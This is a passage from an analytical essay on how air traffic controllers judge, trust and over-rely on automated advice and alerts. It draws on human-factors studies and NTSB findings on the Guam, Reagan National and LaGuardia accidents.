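The first premise is therefore true in the United States today, but Congress and the FAA could change that. IFATCA acknowledges that each country's legal system has the final say. Its policies also conflict somewhat, because it wants controllers to keep making every decision but carry less responsibility for those that computers influence. Both positions are reasonable only if responsibility depends on a real ability to judge the advice. A controller with ten seconds to judge a complicated plan has little such ability, even with a formal right to reject it.

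Moving legal liability away from controllers would not solve the whole problem, since most controllers would still want to prevent accidents. IFATCA similarly writes that blaming the programmers would change neither the outcome nor the controller's own sense of liability.

### Relying on what nobody on the shift can check

People responsible for safety often have to act on instructions and data they have not checked themselves. An airline captain is responsible for the aircraft but turns when a controller says so, usually without seeing all the traffic that made the turn necessary. Pilots also follow the commands of the cockpit's collision-avoidance computer without checking them. Controllers rely on radar and on the altitude that each aircraft's equipment reports.

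This is a good objection to any version of the argument that accepts only checking as grounds for trust. But the third premise also accepts a proven record, which most instruments have. Instruments are also easier to test than advice, because two readings of the same thing should agree, and a wrong one usually shows up eventually. For example, when a pilot reports that a navigation aid on the ground has failed, the FAA has the controller ask a second aircraft whether it has the same problem.

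Controllers can soon tell when radar puts aircraft in the wrong place, because the positions don't match what pilots report. They get much less feedback on a computer's advice about a future conflict. If a controller turns an aircraft as the computer suggests and nothing happens, the turn may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A tool that recommends needless turns could therefore go on doing so for a long time before anyone was sure.

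The argument is hardest to defend for oceanic traffic, where the FAA requires controllers to rely on calculations they have not checked. The FAA's *Air Traffic Control* (2014), an earlier edition of the handbook, states that oceanic controllers "must assume that the conflict probe separation calculations are accurate" and must use the results to keep aircraft apart. They may override the probe only in certain situations, such as when they are applying a separation standard that the software does not support or have already dealt with the conflict. A more recent copy of the handbook on the unofficial site Pointsixtyfive has the same rule.

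According to the FAA's *Advanced Technologies & Oceanic Procedures (ATOP)*, the oceanic system has been fully operational since 2007 at the Oakland, New York and Anchorage centers, which cover 23 million square miles. Its probe looks two hours ahead. Most of the ocean is out of radar range, so controllers could not easily compare the probe's results with a live picture, and earlier manual methods limited how many airline requests they could safely handle. The FAA does not give the system's long record as its reason for the rule, and the lack of a good alternative may have mattered as much.

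The rule applies only to the probe's prediction of whether two aircraft will come too close. The controller still decides what to do about it. The FAA also requires the sector team to keep its entries accurate and timely, and warns that the results may be misleading if the flight information is out of date. Controllers cannot redo the calculation, but they can make sure it starts from the right route and altitude.

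Even so, the oceanic rule shows that the second premise is too strict. The person who acts does not need to have all the grounds, as long as someone in the organization has them. A controller who obeys the rule has an excuse if the probe is wrong. The people who tested the probe have to judge whether controllers should follow it, and controllers have to rely on them to have done that work well. If the FAA wants controllers to follow advice they cannot check, the argument then requires it to be able to show them why the advice is good.

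### How long a check takes

Two jets flying toward each other at the same altitude, each at 480 knots, close at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. If they start 40 miles apart, they are 35 miles from the 5-mile minimum separation and reach it in 35 ÷ 16 minutes, or about 2 minutes 11 seconds.

When a computer recommends that an aircraft climb 1,000 feet, the controller has to notice the message, read it and decide whether it is acceptable. In *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (1992), Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues measured how long this takes. Eight fully qualified controllers from the Fort Worth center worked busy simulated traffic for a total of about 68 hours, using an improved version of the advisory software. They took just under 18 seconds on average to judge a suggestion acceptable, with times ranging from 3 to 71 seconds. The software withdrew suggestions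 after 24 seconds, so some would have disappeared before the controller finished checking them.

The instruction then has to reach the pilot. The researchers estimated from recordings of real radio exchanges that up to 49 seconds could pass between when the advice appears and when the pilot first moves the controls. At 1,000 feet a minute, the climb takes another 60 seconds. In the example, that leaves about 22 seconds to spare. If the controller took 71 seconds to decide, the decision and the climb would use up all 2 minutes 11 seconds, leaving no time for the radio call.

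The controllers had good reason to check the software's suggestions before accepting them. It had no information on weather or restricted airspace, so it could turn an aircraft toward a thunderstorm. It could not offer a solution for 746 of the 1,411 conflict alerts. The controllers generally considered it unreliable and said they would be reluctant to use it with real traffic. Since they had been checking its suggestions for hours, their distrust seems to have come from what they saw rather than from an inability to check.

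These figures are old and come from a few volunteers, who worked without the second controller often present at a busy sector. The earlier test of the prototype gave a shorter average of 12.7 seconds, but its traffic was slightly lighter and the software offered a solution to a larger share of the conflicts. Cardosi and her colleagues presumed that the controllers in the later test gave the messages a lower priority. If so, checking is likely to take longest when the controller is busiest and needs help most. Still, even at the longer average, a controller can usually check one simple suggestion in time.

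A plan that changes the routes or heights of thirty aircraft is harder to check. At 18 seconds per aircraft, a controller would need nine minutes to review it. In that time, an aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 72 nautical miles, so part of the plan would be out of date before the controller finished.

The changes also depend on one another. Checking a single new route means comparing it with 29 other aircraft, but checking thirty new routes means comparing 435 pairs (30 × 29 ÷ 2). An experienced controller can quickly dismiss most pairs because the aircraft are far apart or at different heights. But accepting half the plan may be worse than rejecting all of it, because one flight's new height may be free only if another flight leaves it. A controller who dislikes one change therefore cannot simply reject it and accept the rest.

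Confirming that a plan is free of conflicts is far easier than finding the best one. If thirty aircraft each had just two possible routes, there would be more than a billion combinations. Confirming one of them requires checking 435 pairs of aircraft, which another computer can do almost instantly. Any plan that keeps the aircraft apart satisfies the controller's first duty, even if another would save more fuel.

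En route controllers already use the FAA's trial plans to test their own ideas, and they could test a computer's suggestions the same way. This would catch some bad suggestions, but it would miss an error shared by the program that made the suggestion and the one that checked it. If both used the same wrong wind forecast, for instance, the trial plan could show no conflict on a route that brings two aircraft too close.

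A plan can also be free of conflicts and still be a bad one. It might send ten aircraft into a sector whose controller is already struggling, or rely on a climb that one pilot will refuse because of turbulence. People often know about such problems before the software can account for them. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for large plans that arrive with little time left, and fairly weak for a single reroute that arrives well in advance.

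### How controllers come to trust colleagues and tools

Controllers depend on one another for much of what they cannot check themselves. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, studied how this works in Britain. They watched controllers in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and talked with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college. The study is part of Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents to manage aircraft.

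British controllers work in watches, groups that share the same shifts. Before an aircraft moves from one sector to the next, the two controllers agree on the heading and height at which it will arrive. Handing it over any other way counts as bad controlling. A controller who keeps these agreements day after day gives colleagues evidence of skill and care. Controllers also watch one another work, notice which heights and shortcuts others use, and discuss why. One controller told the researchers that the whole system is better when people know and trust their colleagues.

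Controllers can develop some of this trust by using a tool. One controller described software that pointed out possible conflicts when an aircraft was about to climb. The controller said that at least half of these were not real and that controllers had to learn to weed them out. Another thought that 90 percent of what a tool did was "spot on" but took more care in situations where they remembered it misleading them. These figures are personal impressions, not measured error rates.

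Procter and Rouncefield describe this kind of trust as having contours. A controller may trust a tool with aircraft in level flight but doubt it when one is climbing, and colleagues pass such knowledge on. They conclude that an imperfect AI tool can be useful as long as controllers can recognize when it is likely to go wrong. In *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, a guide for the FAA, Zingale and Woroch (2019) likewise accept that such tools can help even though they are rarely completely reliable.

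This counts against the idea that controllers will accept only flawless software, and it weakens the third premise. Controllers can learn which suggestions are doubtful and spend their time checking those, instead of checking every suggestion or relying on the software's general record. This also helps explain NATCA's complaint that it had no part in testing SMART.

But controllers learn where a tool is unreliable by seeing its errors. Users of a tool that is wrong half the time learn to be careful within a week. If only one suggestion in 100,000 is dangerous, a particular controller may never see one, and if one does appear, years of good advice will have given that person little reason to look closely. This is the strongest case for the fifth premise. The FAA can try to create rare situations in tests and simulations, but the number of trials it needs rises steeply as the danger becomes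 rarer.

A software update may also make controllers' experience with a tool out of date, because it can change the tool's behavior overnight, whereas a colleague's habits usually change slowly. Unless the supplier tells controllers what has changed, they may keep trusting the tool in a situation where it has become worse, or keep checking for a fault that no longer exists.

Most tools cannot answer questions as a colleague can. A controller surprised by an unusual request can ask the controller in the next sector about it and learn that a pilot has reported severe turbulence. The colleague has the same training and has something to lose if the answer is careless. Procter and Rouncefield recommend explanations that link a tool's behavior to the circumstances in which it occurs, which would replace part of this conversation.

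This evidence is useful but limited. Few people were interviewed, the controllers' trust was not compared with the tools' real accuracy, and the tools mostly warn of conflicts. Controllers may take longer to trust a program that chooses what an aircraft should do.

### When refusing is no safer

Even if all five premises hold, it does not follow that the controller should reject the advice. When two aircraft are converging, the controller has to choose a course of action, even if that is to do nothing. A plan the controller makes in ten seconds under pressure may have weaker grounds than the computer's. Controllers know their own reasoning, which makes it easier to correct, but they can still be wrong when they feel confident.

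Whether controllers should follow advice they cannot check depends on what they would otherwise do. If a simple fix is available, such as stopping a climb, the controller has good reason to use it and can ignore a complicated suggestion. If traffic is too dense for a simple fix, following the advice may be better even without a check. But the FAA could come to depend on the advice in such situations. If it let more aircraft into a sector because the software could handle them, controllers would have fewer simple fixes left, and their right to refuse the advice would be less useful.

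### A planning tool that leaves separation to controllers

In an NPR interview that KUNR republished, Phillip Buckendorf, whose company built SMART, said the tool is "not about automating air traffic control." The argument in its original form does not apply to SMART, because the traffic managers who receive its recommendations are responsible for delays and for how much traffic each sector gets, not for keeping aircraft separated. If a traffic manager makes a mistake, other people usually have time to correct it.

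Planners also have more time to check advice. While an aircraft is still at the gate, a planner can look at the weather, call the next facility or ask for another route. Large plans are still hard to check, because a sensible route for one flight may be a poor one once fifty others are using the same gap between storms. But a planner with an hour can at least look at how many aircraft are expected in each sector, while a controller with two minutes could not check thirty separate maneuvers.

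The FAA should also find it easier to build a record of SMART's accuracy. Within hours of a forecast, traffic managers can see whether the storm arrived on time and how many aircraft entered each sector. SMART makes many such forecasts a day, so the FAA could measure its accuracy in ordinary weather within months, although measuring it in unusual weather would take longer.

The argument applies more directly to the controller who has to handle the traffic when SMART's forecast is wrong. That controller had no chance to check or refuse the advice but is still accountable for the result.

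Controllers have always worked with traffic that other people planned, and those people also make mistakes. SMART increases the danger only if its errors are more frequent, larger or harder to anticipate than theirs. To find out, the FAA would have to compare SMART's forecasts with those that traffic managers made without it for the same sectors on the same days.

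## False alarms, missed warnings and how controllers respond to them

Controllers have worked with automatic alerts for decades, so they have had time to learn how far to trust them. An alert warns of a danger without recommending a response, which makes it simpler than an advisory, but the controller has only seconds to judge whether it is real. Most alerts turn out to need no action.

### How the alerts work

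The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents independently of the FAA, describes the conflict alert at Reagan National in its final report on the January 2025 collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The alert uses three algorithms at the same time. One checks for conflicts between aircraft on steady courses, one for conflicts that involve a maneuver, and one for aircraft that are already close together. The controller gets the same alert whichever algorithm triggers it: a sound, a flashing "CA" beside both aircraft, and an entry in a list on the screen.

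The software's projections of aircraft paths go wrong when they don't account for what the pilots intend. Suppose an airliner is climbing through 8,800 feet at 2,000 feet a minute while another crosses ahead of it at 10,000 feet. In 30 seconds the first would reach 9,800 feet, far too close to the second. But the climbing aircraft's pilot has agreed to stop at 9,000 feet, which leaves the full 1,000 feet between them. Software that only extends the climb produces an alert that the controller knows is wrong. Designers could remove that alert by basing the projection on the altitude the pilot was told to stop at. But if a pilot misheard the altitude and kept climbing, the warning would then come later and leave less time to act.

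A minimum safe altitude warning system compares an aircraft's altitude with the height of the ground and obstacles beneath and ahead of it. The software has to distinguish a normal descent to a runway from a descent into a hill. The people who set up the system also choose the area in which it checks aircraft.

Both kinds of alert depend on thresholds, such as how close or how low an aircraft must be before the software reacts. Making a threshold easier to reach catches more real dangers but also produces more false alarms. In April 2024 a controller at New York's Kennedy Airport cleared a Swiss jet for takeoff, and shortly afterward another controller cleared four airliners to cross the same runway. Nobody was hurt, but ASDE-X, the airport's system for tracking traffic on runways and taxiways and warning of conflicts, gave no alert. According to the NTSB's *Events occurred in New York City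 and Burbank, California*, the jet never reached the speed and acceleration at which the software treats an aircraft as departing. A lower threshold might have caught the conflict, but it would probably also have produced false alarms about jets that were only rolling into position.

### Why an accurate system can be wrong most of the time

False alarms are hard to avoid because real conflicts are rare. Suppose software checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, of which 10 are really about to lose separation. It catches 99 percent of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,990 pairs. On average, it will raise 9.9 true alerts and 99.9 false ones. Only about 9 percent of the alerts will be real, so a controller who assumes that any given alert is false will usually be right.

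| | True conflicts | Caught | Missed | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 47% |
| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1%, in safer traffic | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 1% |

The stricter threshold in the second row avoids about 90 false alerts but misses roughly one more conflict. Because a missed conflict can kill people and a false alert takes only a few seconds of attention, the more sensitive setting is better, but only if controllers keep responding to the real alerts. If false alerts led them to ignore more than about 9 percent of real ones, they would act on fewer conflicts than with the stricter setting.

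In the last row, the software is as accurate as in the first, but better planning has removed nine of the ten conflicts, so only one alert in a hundred is real. This is a problem for safety planners because controllers in very safe airspace have the least reason to believe an alert. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) describes a case in the upper airspace of West Africa, where controllers received about one conflict alert a day. Experts reviewed 315 alerts from an 11-month period and judged 313 of them false.

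### Whether controllers stop listening

US alerts are more reliable than that, but many are still nuisance alerts, which meet the system's rules but need no action from the controller. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* that 62 percent of conflict alerts were nuisances in en route facilities and 44 percent in approach facilities and towers. For altitude warnings, the figures were 91 and 61 percent.

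The NTSB gives a higher range for conflict alerts, 81 to 87 percent, based on an earlier study by the same three researchers, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (2007). The study examined 607 alerts from 22 facilities. In 67 percent of the cases where controllers acted, they did so before the alert. Such a late alert may be correct, but it gives the controller no new information. If late alerts also count as nuisances, the 44 and 62 percent figures rise to about 81 and 87 percent, which probably explains the difference.

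Controllers who hear so many false alerts may respond slowly, or not at all, to a real one, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real traffic in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used radar tracks from five US facilities to examine 497 conflict alerts. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how quickly the controller responded, and whether the aircraft lost separation.

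The researchers found that 47 percent of the alerts were false. Controllers at facilities with a higher share of false alerts were no more likely to ignore true alerts, respond late or let aircraft lose separation. As in the FAA's research, controllers had often acted before the alert.

This is good evidence against the idea that false alarms inevitably make controllers careless. It is weaker evidence about how they respond when an alert matters most, which is when they haven't noticed the conflict. A controller who has already turned an aircraft doesn't need to trust the alert. The sample was also small for this purpose. About 263 of the 497 alerts were true, or roughly 53 per facility, so if controllers at one facility had ignored 9 percent of them, the researchers would have seen only about five cases.

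Laboratory experiments have often found that people comply less with alerts that are prone to false alarms. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task that resembled flying while watching a display for conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the students complied with them less often and did better at the tracking task. Ignoring the alerts was therefore partly sensible, since each response took time away from the tracking task.

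The students and the controllers differed in experience as well as tasks. Controllers watch the traffic continuously and usually know about a conflict before the computer warns them, so they can dismiss false alerts without overlooking real conflicts. This advantage shrinks when they are too busy to keep track of every aircraft. The field study and the experiments may therefore both be right, and the effect of false alarms may depend largely on how busy the controller is.

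### The altitude warning at Guam

On August 6, 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 crashed into high ground on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the FAA's *Boeing 747-300*. The FAA's radar facility there had a minimum safe altitude warning system, but it gave no alert because the agency had restricted it to reduce nuisance alarms.

The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) traces the restriction to settings that staff prepared in March 1993 and put into use in February 1995. These limited the warning to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out, which was far from the final approach and covered less than 4 percent of the area within 55 nautical miles. Staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical center had reportedly agreed on the restriction as a temporary measure, but nobody could find a record of this. An evaluation in July 1995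 noted that the warning was inhibited. The following year the FAA installed new software with the same restriction.

After the crash, the FAA restored the warning in 17 days by adjusting its settings. The facility still had about 18 nuisance alarms a day. At that rate, controllers would have heard some 16,000 in the two and a half years between the restriction and the crash. People understandably wanted relief from the alarms, but removing the warning was a poor way to provide it.

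In *Controlled flight into terrain, Korean Air Flight 801, Boeing 747-300, HL7468*, the NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the other two crew members' failure to monitor him effectively. It listed the FAA's restriction of the warning and failure to manage the system as contributing factors. A working alert might not have saved the flight, since a controller would still have had to notice it and warn the crew in time.

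The Guam case is a reason to improve automation rather than reduce it. The nuisance alarms were a real fault, but the quick repair suggests that the FAA could have reduced them much earlier without giving up the warning. When the FAA rechecked all 193 sites that had the warning, it also found faulty settings at Fayetteville, North Carolina, and test flights at 23 sites revealed a previously unknown area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was blocked. The FAA's inspections of new radars had not required a test of the altitude warning. Controllers cannot be expected to find such gaps themselves, because their screens look the same whether a warning is blocked or none is needed.

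### The alert before the Reagan National collision

On the night of January 29, 2025, the tower's conflict alert activated about 26 seconds before an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River.

The controller was handling both helicopters and airplanes, and was talking to another helicopter when the alert began. About six seconds later, he asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight, then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds during the instruction, so the crew did not hear the words "pass behind." The instructor pilot said he had the traffic in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller approved. The instructor had probably identified the wrong aircraft.

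The NTSB found that the controllers never warned the jet's crew about the helicopter, although Scientific American reported in 2025 that they had tried to notify both aircraft. The NTSB concluded that either crew could have acted immediately to avoid the collision if the controller had issued that crew a standard safety alert with the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a climb or turn.

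The controller responded to the alert in six seconds, which is quick for someone in the middle of another conversation, and he told investigators he saw that the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. But his response suited a routine conflict better than an emergency. The NTSB attributed this mainly to workload and time pressure, since asking a crew whether they can see an aircraft takes less thought than working out its position and a safe maneuver. He also expected the helicopter to stay clear, because its crew had already said they could see the jet and pilots had kept themselves apart this way many times before.

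False alarms may have contributed to the accident. Conflict alerts were audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions in the 30 minutes before it. Some of these were the same alert continuing, and the radar recording of the last 18 minutes shows five separate activations. Controllers at the tower said they often received alerts about aircraft that were flying away from each other, or that continued after they had dealt with the conflict. In a presentation to the board, Wilson (2026), who led the human performance group for air traffic control, called desensitization "a concern." The board did not include desensitization in the probable cause, and no one can know whether the controller would have reacted differently after fewer alerts.

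The alert was of little use to the two other people who might have helped. The assistant controller heard it while she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The supervisor, who had been in charge for more than two hours, later could not recall the alert activating.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect how severe the conflict is and then train controllers to use them. An FAA manager testified that the agency could already add different colors or sounds for the three algorithms. This change is sensible because the controller had to decide how urgently to act, but it would not help if the software rated too many harmless conflicts as severe.

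A more ambitious system could also recommend an action to the controller, such as turning the helicopter left. With 26 seconds left, such advice might have been valuable, but the controller would have had almost no time to check it. In the previous 18 minutes, the system might also have recommended several unnecessary turns for aircraft flying low and close to others. The accident therefore supports emergency advice only if designers can first reduce the false alarms.

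The case for automation that works earlier is stronger here. Software for spacing out arrivals had been installed at the approach facility that served Reagan National for 10 to 12 years, but the FAA had never activated it, citing its budget and other priorities. The NTSB found that the software would have given the tower a steadier flow of traffic and reduced the controllers' workload. Without enough space between arrivals, controllers regularly asked pilots to switch to another runway, as they did with the jet that night. The approach to that runway crossed the helicopter route.

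The NTSB mainly criticized the FAA for placing the route too close to the approach path and for relying heavily on pilots to see and avoid one another. The tower had also relied too much on eyesight at night. The NTSB gives no indication that controllers relied too much on the conflict alert.

### The missing alert at LaGuardia

At 11:37 p.m. on March 22, 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at New York's LaGuardia Airport hit a fire truck crossing the runway. The collision killed the two pilots and injured 39 people, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). AIN's *ASDE-X Runway Safety System Failed To Alert in LaGuardia CRJ Collision* (2026) reports that a controller had cleared the truck to cross as the jet descended through 100 feet. One controller was covering both the ground and runway frequencies while the airport dealt with another emergency, according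 to AVweb's *NTSB Prelim*.

LaGuardia's surface warning system, the same kind as Kennedy's, gave the tower no audible or visual alert. The fire truck was in a group of seven emergency vehicles, none of which carried a transponder to identify it to the system. NTSB Chair Jennifer Homendy said the vehicles' tracks were "merging and unmerging" near the runway, so the software could not create a high-confidence track (AVweb's *NTSB* (2026)). Without a reliable position for the truck, the system predicted no conflict.

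Requiring a confident track is a reasonable way to prevent false alarms, because confused radar returns can look like vehicles on the runway. But at LaGuardia, this requirement also hid a real truck. In the example of 10,000 pairs, the absence of an alert was strong evidence of safety, since only about one in 99,000 unflagged pairs was a real conflict. That calculation assumes the software can track all the traffic. A display that showed when the software could not track a group of vehicles would at least have warned controllers not to rely on the absence of an alert.

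Another automated safeguard, the red lights at the runway entrance, did work. These lights warn drivers not to cross, whether or not a controller has noticed a problem. AP's *Firefighter heard 'stop, stop' before LaGuardia jet crash* reports that they were on when the truck began to move and went out about three seconds before the collision. They normally go out two to three seconds before an aircraft reaches the intersection, according to Insurance Journal's *NTSB Cites LaGuardia's Runway Safety System in Collision That Killed 2 Pilots* (2026). The controller noticed the danger without an alert and called "stop, stop, stop," but a firefighter in the truck did not at first know whom the call was for.

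The clearest remedy is to give the existing system better information by fitting airport vehicles with transponders. FOD News reported that regulators had drawn attention to the lack of them the year before the collision. Transponders would give the software a better chance of catching controllers' mistakes, without requiring controllers to trust a computer's judgment any more than they do now. It is less certain that an alert would have prevented this collision, because the jet was already so low when the controller cleared the truck to cross.

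The controller had given the truck's crew permission to cross, and they went ahead while the automatic red lights were signaling them to stop. They may have trusted the controller over the lights, or they may not have noticed the lights. The NTSB's final report, which AIN expected one to two years after the accident, may establish which.

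## Over-reliance on automated advice and the loss of skill

People may ignore a program that often gives false alarms, but they may also stop looking for mistakes in one that is nearly always right. Shem Malmquist, a Boeing 777 pilot who teaches at the Florida Institute of Technology, told Scientific American that people who start depending on automation lower their guard. If he is right, a controller's power to refuse advice protects passengers less than it seems to, because controllers have to notice and understand a mistake before they can reject it.

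### Four ways to lose a veto

Suppose a program advises a controller to have an aircraft climb from 33,000 to 35,000 feet to keep it clear of another flight. The advice is bad because a third aircraft is about to descend through 35,000 feet. The controller can reject the advice but may follow it anyway.

With automation bias, the controller looks only at the two aircraft that the program named, although the third is also on the screen.

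Complacency means monitoring a system too little because one expects it to work. It matters most when the program misses a conflict and gives no advice. The controller then has nothing to veto and has to find the conflict without help.

A controller needs to know where the aircraft are, what each is doing and where it will be in a few minutes. Psychologists call this situation awareness. Controllers who have lost it may study a recommended climb carefully and still approve it because they have forgotten that another aircraft is due to descend.

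Skill fades over months or years and takes practice to restore, whereas awareness can fade and return within a shift. A controller who has lost skill sees that the climb is a bad idea but cannot find a better plan in time, because they have rarely solved such a conflict by hand in recent years.

Better software can make the first three of these problems worse. Out of 1,000 conflicts, a program that flags 90 percent leaves 100 for the controller to find, while one that flags 99.9 percent leaves only one. Searching the screen takes the same effort with either program, but with the better one the controller almost never finds anything and, when busy, has good reason to spend the time on pilots' requests instead. Searching less is therefore partly a sensible use of attention, but it also makes the controller less likely to find the one conflict the program missed.

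### When the aid misses a conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The simulated traffic followed a proposal called Free Flight, under which pilots would share decisions about separation with controllers. When the aid was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In a second experiment, where the aid was inaccurate, controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

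Lack of skill does not easily explain this result, because equally qualified controllers working manually did better. Complacency and a loss of awareness are likelier causes. But the comparison covered only one simulated conflict, and the experiment is more than twenty years old. Free Flight may also have made the problem worse, because controllers remember what each aircraft is about to do more easily when they give the instructions themselves, as US controllers do today.

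In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) tried to explain why aircraft over Sweden lost separation in 2011 and 2012 even though an automated conflict detection tool had worked as designed. A possible explanation, they suggest, is that controllers have less time to search for other conflicts when they are looking at the ones the tool presents. If so, even a controller who distrusts the tool and checks every alert can overlook a conflict elsewhere on the screen. The researchers considered the problem far from solved.

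Raja Parasuraman returned to the subject in a 2010 review with Dietrich Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, which links the two problems through attention. In the October letter that Rep. Ocasio-Cortez's office published, House Democrats cited the review to support their warning about automation bias.

People can resist over-reliance on automated advice. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports an experiment in which 24 people each judged 2,400 times whether two aircraft would come too close. They made some judgments alone and some with an aid that was right 90 percent of the time. The researchers modeled mathematically how people combined the advice with what they saw, and concluded that self-restraint let them gain accuracy from the aid while limiting its misuse. However, the aid gave advice on each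 pair and the participants had to answer every time, whereas a controller watching a whole sector gets no prompt to look at a pair that the software has missed.

### Taking over after a failure

When people notice that a program has failed, they have to do its job themselves. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions. After the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide. How much control people had kept while the system worked made a large difference. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from actively working through information to passively receiving it.

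Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, had 30 people share a task with a computer, dividing the work in various ways. Under normal conditions, people benefited most when the computer carried out the chosen action. But removing people from that part of the work made it harder for them to recover when the automation failed. If the same is true of air traffic control, the automation that helps most under normal conditions may also cause the most trouble when it fails.

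Linda Onnasch and colleagues later found a similar pattern by combining the results of many studies. As automation did more, workload fell and routine performance improved, but people became less aware of the situation and worse at taking over. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

An experiment by Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, partly confirms this concern for air traffic control. In the experiment, 204 students controlled simulated traffic for three half-hour sessions, typically with about eight aircraft on the screen. For half of the students, a program highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students decided which pairs were in conflict. For the other half, a program resolved conflicts itself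 by making one aircraft climb 1,000 feet. Both programs missed the same six of 30 conflicts.

The two groups caught similar shares of the six failures, but students whose program usually resolved conflicts took 12.1 seconds longer on average. In that time, two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each would close by about 3.2 nautical miles, a large part of the 5-mile minimum separation en route. The delay may be greater with real tools, because six failures in an hour and a half gave the students an obvious reason to stay alert that a controller using a highly reliable program would not have.

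The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes on a ten-point scale. When their workload rose one point above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict that the program had missed, and when their fatigue rose by a point, they were 1.4 times less likely to do so. But when their trust rose by a point, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve such a conflict, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple theory of over-trust. The researchers suggest that the trust may have reflected a better sense of what the program would do. In an earlier study, the same team had found that rising trust slowed students down, so the effect of trust remains uncertain.

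An experiment with professional controllers rather than students gave a less worrying result. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026) analyzed 17 controllers who handled dense simulated traffic in France. The controllers worked for eight minutes each with advanced tools, with ordinary tools, and with the advanced tools malfunctioning. During the malfunction, the software sometimes marked a conflict as being handled when it was doing nothing about it. Neither the combined performance score nor the expert observers' ratings differed significantly between the periods. Only 16 percent of the controllers' worst moments came while the tools were malfunctioning.

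This result is encouraging, but it does not refute the earlier findings. The combined score depended on how quickly controllers answered a pop-up question about their own performance, so a controller could miss a conflict and still score well. With only 17 controllers, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The malfunctions also each came right after eight minutes of ordinary work, when the controllers had just been following the traffic themselves, and a failure after months of reliable operation would be a harder test.

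### When an imperfect aid still helps

Experiments on failure can make an imperfect aid seem worse than none, and the FAA had a practical reason to ask whether it was. In 2012 its conflict probe showed alerts only on the screen of the assistant at each sector, and controllers working alone in heavy traffic were likely to look at that screen rarely or never. The agency was considering showing the alerts to the main radar controller as well, but controllers generally thought too many of them were false.

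*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) combined 34 comparisons from 12 studies of people working with and without imperfect aids. On average, an aid improved performance if it was right more than about 65 percent of the time. That estimate was very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval, 39 to 72 percent). An earlier analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon had put the threshold at 70 percent.

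Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and involved people flying aircraft or operating drones, who used the aid for one of their less important tasks. This fits the attention explanation, since people with something more urgent to do have less time to check an aid. One of the studies, by Ericka Rovira and Parasuraman, tested certified controllers. An aid that missed a third of conflicts made almost no difference to their performance. An aid that caught every conflict but gave a false alert one time in four helped them moderately.

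A threshold of 65 percent is not a safe standard for approving software. The analysis included only studies in which people could see all the information the aid used and either knew it could make errors or had seen it do so. Whether a program meets the threshold also depends on what counts as a right answer. If only ten of 10,000 pairs of aircraft are in conflict, a program that never gives an alert is right 99.9 percent of the time. The FAA's probe passed easily when Rein and colleagues counted all the harmless pairs it had correctly left alone, but fell well short when they counted none of them.

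Counting missed conflicts avoids this problem. An aid reduces them if

*c × a + (1 − c) × r < u*

where *c* is the share of conflicts the aid flags, *a* is the share of flagged conflicts that the controller still misses, *r* is the share of unflagged conflicts that the controller misses, and *u* is the share that the controller would miss without any aid.

Suppose a controller working alone misses 5 percent of conflicts, and an aid cuts this to 1 percent for the conflicts it flags. Suppose also that the controller searches less as the aid improves, and so misses more of the conflicts it does not flag. For every 1,000 conflicts, the results might be as follows:

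| Aid | Flagged conflicts missed | Unflagged conflicts missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 50 |
| Flags 90% | 9 of 900 | 30 of 100 (30%) | 39 |
| Flags 95% | 9.5 of 950 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 39.5 |
| Flags 99% | 9.9 of 990 | 10 of 10 (100%) | 19.9 |

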